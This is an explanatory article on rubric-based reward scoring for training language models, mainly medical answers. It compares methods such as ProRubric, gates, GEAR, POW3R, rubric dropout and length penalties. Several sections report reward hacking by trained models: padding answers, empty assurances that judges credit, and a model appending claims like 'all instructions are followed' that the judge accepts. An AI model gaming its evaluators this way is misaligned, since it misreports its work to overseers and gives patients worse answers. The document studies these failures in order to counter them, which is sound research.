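Answers did improve when the researchers added the same heavily weighted criterion to every checklist. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it made up 17% to 33% of the new total weight. With an ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping, and coverage rose slightly.

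*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this result cautiously because the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria in the test. The training judge also seems to have used it mainly to penalize padding. The judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion and 81.7% when the researchers added extra terms to them, but only 57.1% when they deleted the most important sentence. The researchers didn't try the criterion with a small weight, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the weight and how much from the criterion itself.

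### How ProRubric groups criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that scores criteria in groups instead of individually. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. That weight is the sum of the absolute values of the criteria's weights, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

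On the ibuprofen checklist, the two heavy criteria and the penalty could form one group worth 15 points, and the five extras could form another worth 5. Answer X, which gives only the two essential pieces of advice, scores 15 of 20, or 0.75. Answer Y, which has all the extras but never tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist, scores 0.25. Under the ordinary formula, both answers score 0.67.

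Strict grouping also makes it harder to earn anything for light criteria. An answer with the essential advice and three of the five extras would score 0.75, the same as X. With the checklist's earlier invented pass rates (70% for advising the user to ask first and 50% for each extra) and independent verdicts, raising the pass rate for asking first by 10 percentage points would add 7.3 points out of 100 to the average score. The same improvement on one extra would add less than 0.2. The first gain is about 47 times the second, compared with 5 times under the ordinary formula. Grouping could therefore cause the neglect of light criteria that people worry about with ordinary weights.

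ProRubric lessens this by having the language model rewrite each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The judge then gives one verdict on each description. In medicine, ProRubric's overall coverage was higher than the weighted sum's, so it did not generally neglect minor points. But on ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of research topics, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9. The paper reports that ProRubric's answers on ResearchQA sometimes left out niche cases.

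Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that fails the answer on that group however good the rest is. For the car accident, the group on recognising an emergency fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation. Other clauses cover faults that the original checklist didn't mention. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. But the clauses account for little of the overall improvement. When the researchers removed most of them, appropriateness fell only from 36.8 to 34.5.

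The strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to be essential either. A version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3. Putting all the criteria into a single group scored 36.9 but with lower coverage, probably because about two thirds of the answer sets GRPO compared had identical rewards, so the model couldn't learn from them.

### Why ProRubric stays below the untrained model

ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 36.8, 10.8 points above the weighted sum but 17.3 below the untrained model. The paper attributes this shortfall mainly to ProRubric still adding up the groups, so an answer can make up for failing one by passing the others. The scoring therefore still rewards adding material, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

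In the car accident checklist, the group on possible causes has a weight of 118 out of 233, while the group on recognising an emergency has 59. An answer that fails to recommend urgent care but passes the other three groups still keeps 75% of the points. The group on causes is the heaviest because ProRubric adds up the original weights of the criteria in each group, so a subject with many criteria gets a large weight even if another subject is more urgent.

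The untrained model's answers are short and cautious, and they miss most of what the HealthBench criteria require. Judges disagreed on whether ProRubric's answers are better overall. When they compared the medical answers without a checklist and had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over ProRubric in 33.1% of cases, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80.2%.

Combining ProRubric with a mild penalty for drifting gave a better balance, with appropriateness at 48.0, coverage at 30.5, and answers of about 4,900 characters. The weighted sum with the same penalty gave 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage. Most of the damage could therefore be avoided while keeping some of the gain in coverage.

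### Incomplete checklists or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to checklists that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up separate criteria. The best evidence for the second view is that grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9.

The success of the overall mark is weaker evidence, because a judge that gives a single mark can take off points for padding even if no criterion mentions it. The overall mark may therefore work partly by filling gaps in the checklist, which would support the first view.

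The experiments with the added criterion suggest that both views are partly right. Adding the criterion to the weighted sum gained 8.2 points, and replacing the weighted sum with ProRubric gained 10.8. Doing both gained 17.1, close to the 19.0 expected if the two changes fixed entirely separate problems. The resulting score of 43.1 was still 11 points below the untrained model's, so the two explanations together don't account for the whole gap.

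Other researchers have started from the first view. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the checklists before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise the criteria and adjust the weights of groups of criteria during training.

The same checklists can do less damage when they are used to select answers for a model to imitate. One model learned from answers supplied with the checklist dataset, each of which had the highest checklist score among six candidates. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Choosing among six finished answers gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a scoring formula than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning do. But the supplied answers may simply have been better than the small model's own. The model also did worse on two multiple-choice tests of medicine and science.

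### Different results in science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained models on science questions, general dialogue and writing tasks. They compared the domains by scoring answers on four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids unhelpful or repeated material. The table shows how much training changed this score. It also shows how often judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent decisions.

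| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges' ratings disagree almost completely. The trained model's answers were more complete but contained much more unhelpful or repeated material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings apparently favored the extra content despite the length, and GPT-5.6-luna's didn't. The explanation based on additive scoring is also weaker here, because grouping the original criteria or giving one overall mark recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria.

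Medicine may be affected most because its criteria are easy to meet superficially. Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing. It didn't raise the reward in science, where a criterion might require deriving an energy threshold. The science checklists are also much shorter, with 7.5 criteria on average, so it's hard to tell whether the subject or the type of checklist explains the difference.

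Model size could also matter. The experiments with reweighting and grouping used only the two small Qwen3 models, and a larger model that reliably makes the right medical decision would depend less on other criteria for its score. The problem with weak judges does persist in larger models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of wrongly credited criteria increased by about 25 percentage points at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

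Writing is the only domain in which training on the weighted sum improved the answers on all of these measures. The researchers leave this improvement unexplained. It is possibly because models trained on writing work new material into the text, while models trained on medicine append it. But when the researchers added similar amounts of material to the untrained model's answers, where they added it made little difference to the reward.

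## Alternatives to a plain weighted sum

### Gates and caps

ProRubric lets an answer make up for a failed group of criteria by passing the other groups. A gate prevents this, because an answer that fails its condition loses credit that no other criterion can restore. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which gives advice on writing checklists for training, warns that partial credit can go to confidently wrong answers, which is the problem gates address.

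A cap is milder than a gate because it limits the score of an answer that fails the condition instead of setting that score to 0. The table shows the ibuprofen checklist with two gates and a cap of 0.30, which applies if an answer gives a dose or misses a heavy criterion.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate on the dose | Gate on the dose and both heavy criteria | Cap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (both heavy criteria, no extras) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
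| Y (one heavy criterion, all extras) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.30 |
| X plus the error | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Perfect answer plus the error | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

With the weighted sum, an otherwise perfect answer that gives a dose scores the same as X. Either gate prevents this tie, but only the second gate and the cap break the tie between X and Y.

With gating, one wrong verdict can determine the whole score. If the judge wrongly reports a dose in a perfect answer, the weighted sum falls from 1.00 to 0.67, but the gated score falls to 0. A judge that gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random would fail about one flawless answer in seven on at least one of three gated criteria. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* was similar, with 95.0% of criteria right but only 87.3% of whole answers, at about three criteria each.

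Gates also give no reward for partial progress. An answer that misses one of the two heavy criteria scores 0, the same as an answer that misses both. If a weak policy passes the gates in 5% of its answers, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no passing answer, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups.

*Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a gate that allows half credit on one essential criterion. The reward is 0 if an answer scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. A second gate gives 0 for repetition loops and for mixing languages. Models trained with the whole method averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 visual benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models whose reward checked only the final answer. The method makes several other changes too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate.

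The strictest gate gives a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The share of test answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. The test uses the same all-or-nothing rule as the stricter reward, which gives that reward an advantage.

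The paper also reports 55.7% for a reward that averages the two rules and concludes that stricter rewards work better. But the average of that reward's three category scores is 52.8%, which would put it last.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, failing the lightest criterion lowers the score as much as failing the heaviest. This suits a user who sets seven requirements and wants all seven met. But on the ibuprofen checklist, it would give X a 0 for failing to mention naproxen.

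*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, instead sets a threshold on the number of criteria met. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. Meeting some criteria can still compensate for missing others, because any ten are enough to reach the threshold.

### Withholding credit when a precondition fails

A weighted sum gives an answer the full point for listing warning signs even if the answer wrongly calls a drug combination safe. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called GEAR, which links criteria that depend on each other. A model builds the links once for each prompt, before any scoring.

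Each link has a retention factor, which is the share of a criterion's credit that survives if its precondition fails completely. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. For a criterion with one precondition,

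credit = judge's score × (q + (1 − q) × retention factor)

where q is the precondition's own score after any adjustment. If a criterion has several preconditions, the method multiplies their factors.

Suppose that stating the bleeding risk is a strong prerequisite for listing the warning signs. An answer that lists the signs but never states the risk earns 0.20 points for the list instead of 1.00. If the judge is 90% sure that the answer states the risk, the list earns 0.92 points. A hard gate would have to give the list either the full point or nothing.

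Lv and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO and changed only how the reward combined the verdicts. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three training runs for each method:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same links, as hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no links at all. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates discard valid partial credit when the judge makes mistakes. GEAR still gained 5.4 to 6.3 points when other judges used the benchmarks' own scoring instructions. Random links gave no improvement, so the content of the links matters.

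A simpler remedy is to write each precondition into the text of the criterion that depends on it and keep the weighted sum. This raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the gain from GEAR, which reached 73.3. Someone who can edit the checklist could try this first.

The scoring itself takes about 4 milliseconds per answer, so the main drawback is lost credit. When the judge considered both a criterion and its precondition met, GEAR still kept only 27% of the criterion's credit on average, presumably because something further up the chain had failed. Hard gates kept 19%. On 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% and hard gates kept 23%. People who checked 180 links judged 91.7% of them valid, but that check couldn't find links the model had missed.

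Most links probably run from a main point to a detail, so the method tends to reduce the influence of light criteria. It doesn't remove compensation in general. For example, X and Y still tie unless somebody links the extras to the advice to ask first.

Prerequisites for penalties need particular care, because a failed prerequisite shrinks a penalty as well. If mentioning the bleeding risk were a strong prerequisite for "gives a dose", the penalty would shrink from −5.00 to −1.00 in answers that never mention the risk, where a dose is most dangerous.

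### Rescaling each criterion

Sometimes a criterion has little influence because its scores are too close together. If a criterion measures how accurately an answer copies a text, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten might both score above 0.9. *Robust Rubric Rewards* stretches the scores within each group of answers before adding them up. The stretched scores run from 0.5 to 1 if all the answers are above a threshold, from 0 to 0.5 if all are below it, and from 0 to 1 if the group has answers on both sides.

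With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, scores of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.71 and 1.00. Spreading out bunched scores this way gives a criterion more influence, whatever its weight. It has no effect on yes-or-no verdicts, which are already 0 and 1.

Stretching causes problems for the paper's gate, which uses the stretched scores. An answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria in such groups counts as only partly meeting both, so its reward is 0. If every answer in a group fails an essential criterion, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, stretching raises the best score to 0.5, and that answer can pass. Whether an answer passes the gate therefore depends partly on the other answers the policy wrote.

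*V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to describe images faithfully, subtracts the group's average from the scores on each positive criterion and divides by that criterion's standard deviation. This affects yes-or-no verdicts too, because a criterion that 15 of 16 answers meet has about half the spread of one that eight meet, and the division removes that difference. Low-weight criteria then keep their influence even when high-weight ones vary a lot, but a single wrong verdict also keeps its influence.

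*V-Rubrics* also limits which parts of an answer get credit, whereas ordinary GRPO reinforces every word of a good answer equally. If the judge can point to the sentence that meets a criterion, the credit for that criterion covers the answer only up to that sentence, so padding after it earns nothing extra.

### POW3R

Tyagi and colleagues note that heavily weighted criteria are often ones the policy always or never meets. Their method, POW3R, keeps the experts' weights for evaluation but, during training, gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ.

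*RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified version for comparison. This version first reverses penalties so that avoiding a fault counts as a pass. It then calculates each criterion's pass rate within the current group and adjusts the weights according to how much the verdicts vary. Criteria that all the answers pass or all fail keep their original weight, which has no effect on GRPO.

The pass rates determine whether light criteria gain relative weight. Suppose the method multiplies each weight by p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. If two of 16 answers advise asking first and eight mention naproxen, the ratio between the two weights falls from 5:1 to about 2:1. If the pass rates are swapped, it rises to about 11:1.

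Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with ordinary GRPO using three base models and two datasets. POW3R scored higher in 24 of 30 comparisons, which covered average reward and the share of prompts with an answer that met every criterion.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues tested POW3R differently and got a worse result. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical checklists and had a stronger judge grade its answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts the model hadn't trained on. Late in training, POW3R averaged 27.0% and ordinary GRPO averaged 28.2%. Their best scores were about the same, so the difference arose because POW3R declined more after its peak.

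Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria with the most varied verdicts may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. The 1.2-point gap comes from one training run, so it is weak evidence on its own. However, Tyagi co-authored both papers, which makes it less likely that the test was unfair to POW3R.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* drops the assigned points from the training reward. It instead estimates the level of quality that best explains an answer's whole pattern of verdicts, given how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones. A criterion with few assigned points can therefore count for more than one with many. Averaged over four datasets, the share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher for models trained this way than for models trained with ordinary GRPO, with one run each. The method assumes that better answers are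 more likely to meet each criterion. This assumption fails when a length limit conflicts with criteria that reward extras.

### Rubric Dropout

A fixed checklist rewards the same shortcuts at every step of training. For example, a policy can learn to open every answer with a neat summary and earn the point for good organisation each time, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Yang and colleagues remove a random share of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. They score all answers to a prompt on the same reduced checklist and use the full one for testing.

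The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the last third of a 600-step run:

| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine (HealthBench-Hard) | Science (ResearchQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slows the decline in score. In science, the drop from the peak was 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria removed. The peaks were close. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining ones covered too little of what makes an answer good.

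The method needs no extra calls to the judge, which already grades all the criteria at once. But most of the problem remains. In medicine, the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge rejected on 40.4% of criteria without dropout and on 37.2% with half the criteria removed.

Yang and colleagues point out that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout doesn't change the average balance between criteria. The division shifts the balance toward criteria with small weights. In the earlier example with four answers, advising the user to ask first raised the advantage by 1.96 and mentioning naproxen raised it by 0.39. Either criterion raises it by 2 when it is the only one left. If training drops each criterion half the time, the average increases are 0.99 and 0.60, so the ratio falls from 5:1 to less than 2:1. The effect would be smaller on a long checklist, where other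 criteria would still vary.

Dropout also removes penalties at random. At a rate of 50%, an answer that gives a dose of ibuprofen goes unpenalized in half of the training steps. Exempting serious faults from dropout would be easy, but a criterion that is always present is again a fixed target.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken ordinary dropout because one copy often survives. If a checklist states the same requirement five times, dropping each criterion independently with a 50% chance removes all five copies only about 3% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

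### Credit for empty assurances

*MetaRubric* deals with judges that give credit for content that isn't in the answer. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether this varies by region. The checklist requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

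To test how often judges give credit for general statements alone, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it, leaving only the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. As a control, the researchers deleted general statements and kept the required content. GPT-4o-mini then gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts therefore depended little on whether the required content was present.

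*MetaRubric* has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports that content. The answer's credit for the criterion is the lowest of the three scores. An answer that states the wrong sample size contains the required kind of information but doesn't meet the criterion, so it earns no credit.

The checklist reward also can't exceed a score for how well the evidence supports the answer's claims overall, and irrelevant, incoherent or padded answers lose up to half of what remains. A small model then takes a multiple-choice quiz using only the policy's answer. Its results form part of the reward, and assurances without facts don't improve them.

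The method also moves weight towards types of criteria that the policy fails more often than average. Limits on these changes are meant to stop a frequently missed nice-to-have from outweighing a must-have. Criteria with small weights can therefore gain influence, but less freely than with POW3R.

Models trained with the whole method beat GRPO with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. These figures don't isolate the effect of the three scores. Taking the minimum of the three scores also makes the judge stricter with good answers. If each score is wrongly low 5% of the time, independently, a criterion that deserves credit loses some of it in 14% of cases. The minimum doesn't help if the judge misreads an assurance the same way all three times.

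### Criteria against known tricks

He and colleagues found a cruder version of the problem. In their early experiments, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge accepted them as true. Their training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), therefore adds two criteria to every checklist. The answer must be clean, without odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, so that the last sentence isn't cut off.

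Yang and colleagues call these negative criteria, but they are worded positively, since a good answer gets a yes to both. They work like penalties because RIFL's reward is all or nothing, so failing either one loses the whole reward. They would be much weaker in a weighted sum. If the ibuprofen checklist had such a criterion at 1.00, a boast that failed it but convinced the judge to credit an unmet 5.00 criterion would still gain 4 points.

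He and colleagues say that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Without these criteria, the model tended to produce boasts or overlong answers. They give an example and a qualitative description as evidence, but don't count how often this happened. They also trained a better judge, which probably helped too. Its agreement with people was 0.728, up from 0.515, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

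A fixed list like this takes little effort to apply, but it catches only tricks that someone has already noticed. The remark about regional guidelines in the stent example would pass both criteria, because it isn't a self-evaluation and doesn't break off mid-sentence.

### Subtracting points for length

HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

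adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

The length is the number of characters in the final answer, excluding hidden reasoning, and c is 0.0000294, so an answer loses about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000. The same report uses a rate of 7.84 points per 1,000 characters for HealthBench Hard.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 41.21. KMed's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT's about 1,700, which implies unadjusted scores of roughly 41.7 and 38.9. KMed leads by about three points before the adjustment and trails by 16 after it.

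It would also have exposed much of the padding described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Coverage rose by 5.5 points, but answers grew by about 8,700 characters each, so the lower of the two rates would turn that gain into a loss of about 20 points.

As a training reward, the adjustment would discourage speculative padding but not useful detail. On the ibuprofen checklist, the lower rate deducts 0.3 points for a 100-character sentence, and meeting a light criterion adds 6.7. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 4% chance of meeting the criterion, or 12% at the higher rate. For a heavy criterion, the thresholds are about 1% and 2%. Light criteria thus lose more influence than heavy ones, especially on long checklists, where each light criterion adds fewer points.

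The formula adds points to answers below 2,000 characters, so an empty answer scores 5.9 at the lower rate and 15.7 at the higher one. A policy could also gain points by using abbreviations and dropping explanations to save characters, which would make its answers harder for patients to read. Shorter answers aren't always more appropriate, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed with its halved length limit.

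### Reporting more than one number

Changing the formula isn't always necessary. A benchmark can keep its weighted sum and publish the parts separately, so that readers can see what the total hides. Suppose two models answer many prompts like the ibuprofen question, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive points earned, out of 15 | 11.50 | 12.50 |
| Points lost to the penalty | 0.05 | 0.15 |
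| Answers that miss a heavy criterion | 10% | 30% |
| Answers that give a dose | 1% | 3% |
| Score with weights of 5 and 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Score with weights of 10 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The usual score puts B ahead by six points. The two percentages show that B leaves out essential advice three times as often as A and gives a dose three times as often. Someone choosing a model for patients would probably want A.

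The last row shows that the ranking depends on the weights, though the penalty changes along with the heavy weight. The two models tie when a heavy criterion is worth about nine light ones, and reporting that ratio is more useful than reporting one or two alternative rankings. These calculations need no further judging because they use the benchmark's existing verdicts on individual criteria, but other people can repeat them only if the benchmark publishes those verdicts.

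*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports both the share of criteria met and the weighted share of points. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives scores with and without the length adjustment, whereas *InclusionMed* (2026), a broader medical evaluation, reports only adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional. From the adjusted score alone, a reader can't tell whether a model scored lower because its answers earned fewer points on the criteria or because they were longer.

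Splitting a score into points earned and points lost doesn't always separate omissions from errors. *OPD Before RL* (2026) quotes a HealthBench checklist for a user with neck pain that takes off 5 points if the answer doesn't say when to seek professional help. This omission isn't a false statement, but the split would count it under points lost. Sorting the criteria by whether they describe an omission or a false or harmful statement would be clearer than sorting them by the sign of the weight.

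A report should also state the scoring formula. When Mahmoud and colleagues reworded HealthBench's penalties as credit for avoiding faults, all their scores rose, because the model avoided most of the faults anyway. A reader who compared those scores with ordinary HealthBench results would see an improvement that came only from the change in formula.
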